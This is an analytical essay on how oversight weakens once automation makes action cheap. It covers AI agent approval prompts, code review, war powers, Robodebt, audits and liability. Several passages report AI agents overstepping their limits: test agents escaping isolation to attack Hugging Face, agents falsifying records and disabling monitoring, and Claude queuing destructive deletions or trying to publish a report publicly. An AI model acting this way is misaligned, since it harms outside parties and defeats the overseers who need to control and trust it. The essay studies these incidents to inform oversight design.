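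Other data suggest that people pay least attention to agents where they might be needed most. Humans had some involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic attributes the gap to the impracticality of approving every step as the steps multiply. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that people are choosing better which actions to check.

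There is also some evidence that oversight becomes better targeted. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take a particular action. People evidently read the plans, although they may reject one because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who no longer approves his own agents' steps and runs three or four sessions at once. He goes back to reviewing each item himself when the work affects other teams, so he gives his attention to the actions that could harm someone else.

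To help settle the question, researchers could hide a dangerous action in a session that an experienced user has allowed to run, and record how often the user stops it in time. If users stopped far more than the 13.6 per cent that testers caught through prompts, watching would be a better method than prompts. It would still not help with the overnight job, because the user would be asleep.

### When reading takes longer than writing

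Without the prompts, people check the work when the job is finished. At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, research agents work overnight and have finished changes ready for people to review by morning. Among Anthropic's business customers, those who used the automated check submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reads before accepting.

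In 2025 the analytics company Faros AI reported on more than 10,000 software developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98 per cent more pull requests, but reviewing each one took 91 per cent longer. It seems more likely that changes were waiting in a queue, since nearly twice as many were arriving, though longer reviews could also mean that people were reading more closely. The data compare teams that chose how much AI to use, so they can't show that AI caused the delay.

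Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on that October. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. At the same reading speed, if a day's output took an hour to review in 2024, it would take more than 45 hours in 2026, so engineers must be relying on software for much of the review or reading only part of the code. The figures don't show whether the code got worse, but they fit the prediction in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of producing work would fall faster than the cost of verifying it.

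The same imbalance can weaken fire-alarm oversight. The developers of curl, a free program that transfers data between computers, used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws. In January 2026 the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced an end to the payments after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. More than 15 per cent of reports had once described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5 per cent did, so the maintainers were reading more than twenty reports for each real flaw.

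AI made it easy to report security flaws in curl, and its developers received so many false reports that they reduced the incentive to submit them. Outsiders can still report flaws for free. More accurate models should reduce the number of false reports, but a person still has to read every accurate report and fix the flaw it describes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and that OpenAI had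 invited to investigate.

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had been told to hack within the test, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED explains, and nobody had told them to break into another company. METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

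OpenAI had paid for the computing, and Hugging Face had to find and stop the intrusion, which it did on its own. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

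### What brought in the public overseers

State governments reacted within weeks. In August a coalition of state attorneys general cited the attack in demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the company's "complete lack of oversight". OpenAI said that month that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

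California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state wants a court to order changes and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance. The same article reports the reply of an OpenAI spokesman, who said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack.

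It is harder to say what prompted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September, after the attack, but had begun it earlier. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* puts the start in the summer, while Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, say only that it was earlier in the year. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, is the most specific, reporting that the inquiry began before OpenAI's admission of 21 July. All three accounts can be right if the FTC began in June or the first three weeks of July.

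OpenAI's admission therefore probably didn't start the inquiry. A senior official told Reuters that it concerns the dangers AI might pose to consumers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also accused AI companies of alarming Americans to win support for rules that keep out smaller competitors. Still, the attack and similar incidents appear to have influenced what the FTC asked for. On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

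The states' response looks like fire-alarm oversight working well. A victim raised the alarm, officials used their power to compel evidence, and a state first sued over the attack about four months later. Robodebt's victims waited more than three years for the government to stop the scheme. The alarm also led investigators to problems nobody had complained about. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI can still contest these figures in court.

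But those incidents are also the best reason to doubt that the alarm is reliable. If the figures are right, OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 50 times without the public knowing. The victim of the attack that became known was unusually capable. It was a technology company with engineers who could detect an intrusion and an audience that would listen, whereas a dentist's office might never have noticed. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack, but that case too was about people who said they had been harmed, in this instance by ChatGPT (SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the claims).

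California's evidence could show how far oversight depends on a visible victim. If most of the undisclosed incidents harmed nobody outside OpenAI, regulators missed them because there was no one to complain. If many harmed outsiders, having a victim wasn't enough to alert regulators, and they must have noticed the attack because of its size or its target's fame.

### How far the comparison with drones and welfare software holds

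The drone and welfare cases suggest some expectations about AI agents, but most of these rest on analogy. The data on prompts come from users at their screens and don't measure whether managers, courts or legislatures give a task less attention once an agent does it cheaply.

AI agents differ most from drones in the risk they pose to their own side. An agent usually works inside its owner's systems, with its owner's permissions, so its mistakes often hurt the owner first. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An automated check stopped it. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

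If the military cases are a guide, these losses should draw attention that drone strikes didn't, though small losses may not. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how a Claude agent that ran a vending machine at The Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. They call the financial losses trivial, and an overseer who judged the case by the money would have ignored it. But they consider the implications serious, because the agent could neither do its job reliably nor recognise what it was unable to do.

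Agents keep better records than most of the officials and officers discussed so far. METR could read about 1,300 full transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. No congressional committee had anything like that for a drone strike. But reading them was a large undertaking. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits, supplied free by OpenAI, for this and other work. That comes to roughly $300 per transcript if the other work is ignored. METR still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

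The records weren't entirely trustworthy either. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though METR saw this only on a small scale. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. Drones don't edit their own video, though it can mislead an untrained viewer. METR also relied on the company it was investigating, much as the intelligence committees relied on the CIA. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it stands by its conclusions and that, with exceptions it noted, the removals left out nothing important to them.

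The military rules are a poor model for overseeing AI agents because agents can act so quickly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a report sent at the War Powers Resolution's 48-hour deadline would have arrived after about four-fifths of it was over. Robodebt, by contrast, ran for years, and a minister could have stopped it on any day. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that regulators who check only occasionally lack the tools to oversee agents or intervene.

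An AI agent can do something harmful that nobody asked for, even when its instructions are harmless, because it works out the intermediate steps itself. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website. Reading the instruction to upload the report would not have revealed that danger. Experience with drones or Robodebt does not prepare an overseer for this problem. A drone fires when its crew decides to fire, and Robodebt's program applied a bad rule exactly as its designers intended, so anyone who read the rule could have predicted the false debts.

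This also brings software closer to the agents of principal–agent theory. OpenAI's agents pursued a passing score by means their principal had never approved, so overseeing them is much like overseeing an official with interests of their own. The analogy with welfare software therefore probably understates the problem. But many copies of an agent run on the same model, so a thorough investigation of one failure may help overseers by revealing a tendency that the other copies share, though this too is an inference.

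### The power to refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds a much larger argument on the fact that people replaced by software can no longer object. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work, so they can't neglect people entirely. Workers can strike, or refuse jobs in an industry they think is harmful.

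AI labour weakens the influence people have as workers and as taxpayers. A harmful industry that can't find willing staff could run on capable AI workers, and unions would lose their leverage. A government funded by taxes on AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to represent its citizens. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies and governments would replace people gradually because AI was cheaper, and those that held back would lose out to those that didn't. They don't assume that any AI system seeks power or turns on its makers. They think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent.

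One objection is that people have refused less often than the argument suggests, as the Australian staff who averaged incomes by hand and the Dutch fraud investigators show. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies run by human labour have done abhorrent things, including genocide. But they argue that dependence on people set an outer limit, because systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. That limit does little to help someone with a false debt, since it takes effect only when the system collapses.

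The reply is weaker against a more modest version of the argument, in which employees matter as witnesses, as Robodebt's whistleblowers did. Suppose each employee who sees a wrong has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 500 employees, the chance that at least one reports it is more than 99 per cent. With ten, it is about 10 per cent, so reports could become unlikely even if an organisation didn't replace everyone.

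Software can also refuse to carry out an action. Claude Code's automated check, for example, is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. In some cases this may be more dependable than relying on a tired employee. But the company that makes the software decides what it refuses and can change those rules, whereas an employer can't change a clerk's conscience. And when a program blocks an action, nobody outside the organisation learns of the attempt unless the organisation has agreed to report it.

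## What can replace the lost costs

When GPS trackers made it cheap to follow a car, the Supreme Court replaced the practical obstacle with a legal one. Legislatures and managers could do something similar for drone strikes, automated decisions and AI agents. The table groups the main options by the effect of the lost costs that each one restores.

| Substitute | Example | What it restores | What it still needs |
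|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers based on actions or harm | A vote before bombing can continue | The need to ask permission | A majority willing to refuse |
| Routine inspection | An audit of random welfare decisions | Knowledge of harm when nobody complains | Independent inspectors with access to the facts |
| Deliberate friction | A person's approval for irreversible steps | A limit on numbers, and a chance to object | A reviewer who reads the case |
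| Charges for harm | Compensation for each false debt | A reason to choose cases carefully | Someone who can prove the harm |

### Triggers that don't depend on American losses

The simplest way to fix the War Powers Resolution would be to define "hostilities" without regard to who is in danger. *Guilt by Association*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, suggests that Congress consider the National Security Powers Act, a bipartisan bill that would clarify the word. The version senators introduced in 2021 defined hostilities as any use of lethal force by or against American forces, including remote and intermittent force. It also shortened the 60-day limit to 20 days and automatically cut off funding when the time ran out. Under the bill's definition, the campaign against alleged drug boats would have counted as hostilities from the first strike.

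A new definition would close only one of the gaps presidents have used. *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of “Hostilities”* (2026), from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, describes two others. Presidents have restarted the 60-day clock, as Reagan and Biden did, and have argued that forces already in an area when fighting began were never "introduced" into it. Under that argument, a warship that had patrolled a coast for months could bomb it indefinitely.

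A reform would also have to get past the president whose power it limits. Congress managed this in 1973 by overriding Nixon's veto, but by then the Vietnam War had killed tens of thousands of Americans. Congress may not have the votes to regulate wars that put few Americans at risk until after another war with heavy losses.

An expiry date avoids part of this problem because permission ends unless Congress renews it. In *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Schleusener proposes that Congress reauthorise semiautonomous lethal operations every two years. Schleusener also calls for a named human decision-maker for every remote strike and automatic public reports when the United States uses force against civilian vessels.

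An expiry date can force lawmakers to decide whether to renew a surveillance power, but Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records only after the public had learned about it. The government collected the records under section 215 of the Patriot Act. Congress renewed the section in 2011, while the programme was still secret. Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. When the section expired in 2015, Congress restored it only in a law that ended the bulk collection.

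Congress can also withhold money until an official hands over information. In December 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that would withhold a quarter of Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the armed services committees unedited video of the boat strikes and the orders behind them, according to Michigan Public's *Senate passes $901 billion defense bill* (2025). Six months later the Senate committee asked for unedited video again and proposed to withhold three quarters of the budget, according to Stassis's *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). It also wanted overdue investigations of three strikes in Yemen and of a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 165 people.

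Harm to foreigners prompted these demands, so a committee can act even when no American has died. The second request doesn't prove that the first produced nothing, because it may have covered newer strikes. But losing travel money is a small penalty for a defence secretary with damaging footage to withhold, and neither condition would have stopped a strike.

A ban on spending would do more, but the same committee rejected one for the Iran war by 14 votes to 13. In July 2026 Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in protest at the war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). They had a better opportunity in December, when government funding was about to run out and Republicans needed their votes to renew it.

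ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026) describes the resulting proposal, which negotiators were still discussing on 5 December. The proposal would forbid spending on offensive operations against Iran until Congress authorised them. Defensive operations could continue if the administration notified Congress within three days.

This kind of ban doesn't depend on the meaning of "hostilities". It doesn't require an expensive war either, because the whole government needs funding whatever a particular campaign costs. Yet the senators aimed their proposal at the war that had killed Americans and raised fuel prices. *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (Bert, 2026) argues that a unified Congress could use the annual defence act to end the boat strikes too. Congress has the power in both cases, but its members still have to care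 enough to use it.

The proposal has other weaknesses. Trump has repeatedly called the war defensive, so the administration could try to continue it under the exemption. The proposal also relies on the threat of a government shutdown, which would hurt people who have nothing to do with the war. Rainey (2026) reports in *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* that Representative Rosa DeLauro, a Democrat who wants the war to end, objected that "shutting the government down does not end the war".

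### Checking a random sample

Random inspection can find harm that nobody has reported. In the earlier example of an automated office, software took 100,000 actions a year. Of these, 1,000 were harmful, but only 20 of the harmful ones became known. If an auditor opens the files for 1 per cent of the actions, chosen at random, those 1,000 files will include about ten harmful actions.

An audit that finds ten harms in 1,000 files uncovers fewer than the 20 complaints did, but it also lets the overseer estimate the total. The true rate is probably between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent, or 500 to 1,800 harms a year, so the complaints revealed only a small fraction of the problem. At half an hour per file, the audit takes 500 hours, about a quarter of one employee's year, while reading every file would take 25 employees a full year. If the ten harms have the same cause, staff can search the other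 99,000 files for it.

A random sample is a poor way to find rare disasters. If ten of the 100,000 actions are catastrophic, a 1 per cent sample has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them.

Auditors also need a standard that is independent of the department they audit. The Ombudsman relied on the department's information when it examined Robodebt. An auditor who did the same would have approved debts based on averaged income that a payslip could have disproved.

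There is good evidence that audits can change behaviour. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, which compared what each village said it had spent with engineers' estimates of what the road had cost. The share of spending that had gone missing was about eight percentage points lower in villages that were told government auditors would certainly inspect their project, instead of the usual 4 per cent chance. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

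In Olken's study, audits, a form of police-patrol oversight, worked better than an effort to improve fire-alarm oversight. But Olken tested audits that were certain to happen. A 1 per cent chance of an audit might deter very few people, so auditing a small sample is probably more useful for measuring harm than for preventing it.

Official casualty reports are a weaker form of inspection because the armed forces examine their own strikes. Trump revoked one reporting requirement in 2019. The overdue investigations of the Yemen and Minab strikes suggest that even a committee with legal powers can wait a long time for answers.

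### Who hires the auditor

Six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

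An experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, suggests that these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories there hired the firms that measured their pollution, and the firms tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories reduced their pollution.

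The six AI companies will hire their own auditors, which is closer to Gujarat's original system. A government that wanted more reliable reports could collect a fee from each company and assign the auditors itself.

### Slowing things down on purpose

*Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), by the legal scholar Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle, describes systems that engineers have deliberately made slower or more wasteful. One is a stock exchange that sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable. The delay, about 350 millionths of a second, makes almost no difference to ordinary investors, but it removes the advantage of traders who profit from being slightly faster, even if nobody is watching them.

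Human review is a more common kind of friction, but it requires attention. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what an overseer must be able to do: understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. The law requires that someone be able to intervene, but not that a person approve every decision.

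These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) explains. Evidence about how well Article 14 works is therefore some way off.

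Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) gives reasons to doubt that human oversight will work well. Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm's advice is wrong. Green also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because having a human reviewer makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and then gives the agency and the software company someone else to blame.

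Medical research supports the doubt about people's abilities. In a study cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance came from over-relying on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving each case as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that becomes rubber-stamping when there are many cases. The best evidence for human review is still Michigan's lower error rate when an employee took part, though those cases may have been easier.

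Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works, before using it. The public would then have a say. An agency could gather some of this evidence by planting known errors among real cases. If reviewers caught only three of 20, the agency would know not to rely on the reviewers.

If one reviewer catches 15 per cent of errors, adding a second who independently catches the same share would raise the total to only about 28 per cent, for twice the work. Protecting reviewers who disagree with the software may be more useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the software should not harm a reviewer's career, which matters most where managers judge staff by how many cases they complete.

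### Limits for AI agents

A company could require a person's approval only for actions that nobody can undo. If 0.8 per cent of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, people would review 800 of every 100,000, fewer than in the random audit. They might also read the requests more carefully if they saw fewer of them, as Anthropic's testers seem to have read more carefully early in a session.

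It is hard to decide which steps count. Sending an email is clearly irreversible. Opening a confidential file changes nothing on the computer, but if the agent later includes its contents in a public report, opening it was the decision that mattered.

Another option is to limit how much an agent may spend, or how many actions it may take, before someone must approve more. Requests for approval would give managers a reason to ask questions, as requests for larger budgets once did. For the agent that tidied a shop's catalogue overnight, a limit of 1,000 actions would stop most of the harmless work, but limiting it to ten emails instead of 40 would barely affect that work and would cut the suppliers' costs from $400 to $100.

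Any such limit has to cover the combined actions of all the agents a person or company runs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a limit of 100 actions per agent would still have allowed 70,000 in total. Users can also set the limit so high that the agent never reaches it, just as many turn off approval prompts.

### Making the actor pay

An organisation that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, and somebody inside it has to budget for the payments. But if victims have to sue to be paid, the organisation pays only for harm that people complain about. Suppose each of the automated office's 1,000 harms costs the victim $2,000, or $2 million in total. If only the 20 people whose harm was discovered receive compensation, the office pays $40,000, or 40 cents per action. To make it pay the full $2 million, courts would have to award each of the 20 fifty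 times what they lost.

A regulator could use the random audit instead. Ten harms in a 1 per cent sample imply about 1,000 overall, so the regulator could charge the office $2 million even if nobody complained. The charge would be imprecise, because the sample could easily contain five or 15 harms by chance, making it $1 million or $3 million. Averaging the results over several years would reduce the error.

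American food assistance already works somewhat like this. States review a random sample of cases, and a state whose payment error rate stays too high can have to pay the federal government. This gives states a reason to avoid errors, but also to hide them. In 2017 Virginia, Wisconsin and Alaska paid more than $16 million in total to settle federal allegations that they had biased the reviews to make their error rates look lower.

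Compensation for Robodebt came too late to influence the scheme, and taxpayers are paying for it. Such payments would make officials more careful only if they came out of the officials' own department's budget while the programme was still running.

People harmed by military strikes have less chance of payment, because American law largely bars claims for damage done in combat. Human Rights Watch has asked Congress to set aside compensation for the families of those killed in the boat strikes, according to OccupySF's *Rights Groups Demand Stronger Congressional Action Over Trump ‘Murder’ on High Seas* (2025). Such a fund would help the families, but it would give the Pentagon a reason to limit strikes only if the money came from its own budget.

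The European Commission proposed a directive on harm done by AI that would have adapted court procedure to how hard it is to get evidence about AI systems. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and had not offered a replacement by September 2026, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*.

### When automation makes watching cheaper

All these substitutes ration human attention, on the assumption that it will stay scarce. Caputo (2026) disputes that assumption in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but judges, legislators and the public then struggle to understand the experts' decisions. American law has responded by requiring more records, reasons and opportunities to comment, and these requirements have themselves become a burden. The government took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air.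 Officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation.

AI could let overseers search a record of that size with little effort. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions the new limit depends on, or which comments the agency never answered. Caputo also wants agencies to keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests and changes. If an update effectively changed the rule a system applies, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. Judges would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems, rather than simply trusting agency expertise.

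One audit of a system can cover many decisions, so the work of oversight could grow more slowly than the number of decisions. American federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". A well-staffed legislative committee could read a file on each of those 445 uses, which would be impossible for millions of individual decisions.

The automated office shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a program reads all 100,000 files and flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 2,880 files, of which 900 contain harm. An auditor who checks 1,000 of the flagged files will find about 312 harms, rather than the ten a random audit would find. Even if the program wrongly flags 20 per cent of the harmless actions, the auditor will find about 43. Random audits are still useful for finding what the program misses, but they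 are not enough on their own to help the victims.

Checking every file this way would cost $1,000 at one cent per file, or $30 million at $300 per file, a very rough estimate of what METR's investigation cost per transcript. A welfare file is much simpler than a long record of an agent's work, so the real cost would probably be nearer the lower figure. But an overseer needs its own money to pay for this checking. A legislature that relied on an agency's own AI to explain the agency's decisions would be in much the same position as METR, which depended on OpenAI's computing credits.

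Making records easier to read also doesn't give anyone a reason to act on them. Robodebt continued after tribunal members had recognised its flaw. Caputo's proposal handles this problem better than most, because an agency that skipped its audits would have a weaker case in court. It would help less with military strikes, since judges usually refuse to rule on the president's use of force.

### Checks that people learn to pass

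A check that works well at first can become less effective as people learn how to satisfy it. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, formally models what happens when a government builds automated checks and a less scrupulous government inherits them. The checks pass or flag each proposed action by stable criteria, so the new leaders can submit a doubtful policy, see what is flagged, and rewrite the policy until it passes. In an older bureaucracy they would have had to win over many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist.

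In the model, a leader can break the rules openly or find an abusive action that the checks allow. The total risk is the chance that open abuse succeeds, plus the chance that it fails but the permitted abuse works. Stricter records and more standardised criteria reduce open abuse but make the checks easier to learn. The following invented figures show how the balance between these two effects can shift.

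| How standardised the checks are | Open abuse succeeds | If not, abuse passes the checks | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| Moderately | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| Highly | 10% | 40% | 46% |

Expanding automation can also increase the danger, even if nobody weakens a safeguard. In the basic version of the model, if insiders find an average of μ usable loopholes, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − e^(−μ). With an average of half a loophole, that chance is 39 per cent. If the government doubles the reach of the system and the average rises to one, the chance is 63 per cent. A government under pressure to save money can expand automation quickly, whereas independent reviewers need laws, budgets and staff.

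Peterson's argument is theoretical and does not measure any real government. Its result also depends on the law remaining uncertain in some cases. If clearer rules remove enough of those cases, more standardisation can reduce both kinds of abuse. But there is reason to take the problem seriously, because states have been accused of biasing their food assistance reviews and OpenAI's agents showed an apparent interest in how their test was scored.

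The model supports some of the other substitutes. Limiting how many proposals a leader can submit reduces trial and error. Reviewers who don't work for the people carrying out the policy are less likely to give hints. Random audits help because nobody knows which cases the auditor will choose, although officials can still learn what auditors look for if the questions never change. Fast remedies also help because an abuse that courts reverse within a week achieves less than one that lasts for years.

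### The price of friction

Delay can hurt the people that oversight is supposed to protect. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the new limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. At that rate, a year spent on procedure could lead to thousands of early deaths, though some of the procedure may have improved the rule.

Suppose the automated office decides claims for benefits and has a person check every decision before it takes effect. At ten minutes each, the checks need about eight full-time employees. If the queue adds a week to each decision and the reviewers catch half of the 1,000 harmful ones, 99,000 people with correct decisions wait a week so that 500 others avoid harm. That is 198 weeks of waiting for each harm prevented. A week's delay could make someone waiting for a first payment miss the rent, but it does no damage to someone who might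 receive a false debt notice. It therefore makes more sense to require review before an office takes money away than before it pays money out.

Putting pilots back in danger would be the most direct way to restore the old risk of going to war, but it would risk some people's lives to draw attention to the deaths of others. None of the proposals does this, but a slow approval process could also get soldiers killed if they had to wait for permission to defend themselves. The Iran proposal avoids this by allowing defensive operations first and requiring notice afterwards. However, this exemption is also the easiest way for a president to evade the ban, and it is hard to see how Congress could prevent this without endangering troops.

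Friction often stops AI agents from doing useful work, and nobody sees the loss. If an agent finds a serious security flaw at midnight and must wait until nine for permission to fix it, attackers have nine more hours to use it. But a repair made without review could take the company's website offline. The manager who sets the rule has to compare the likely damage from an attack with that from a bad repair, and the answer may differ between a hospital's records and a shop's product catalogue.
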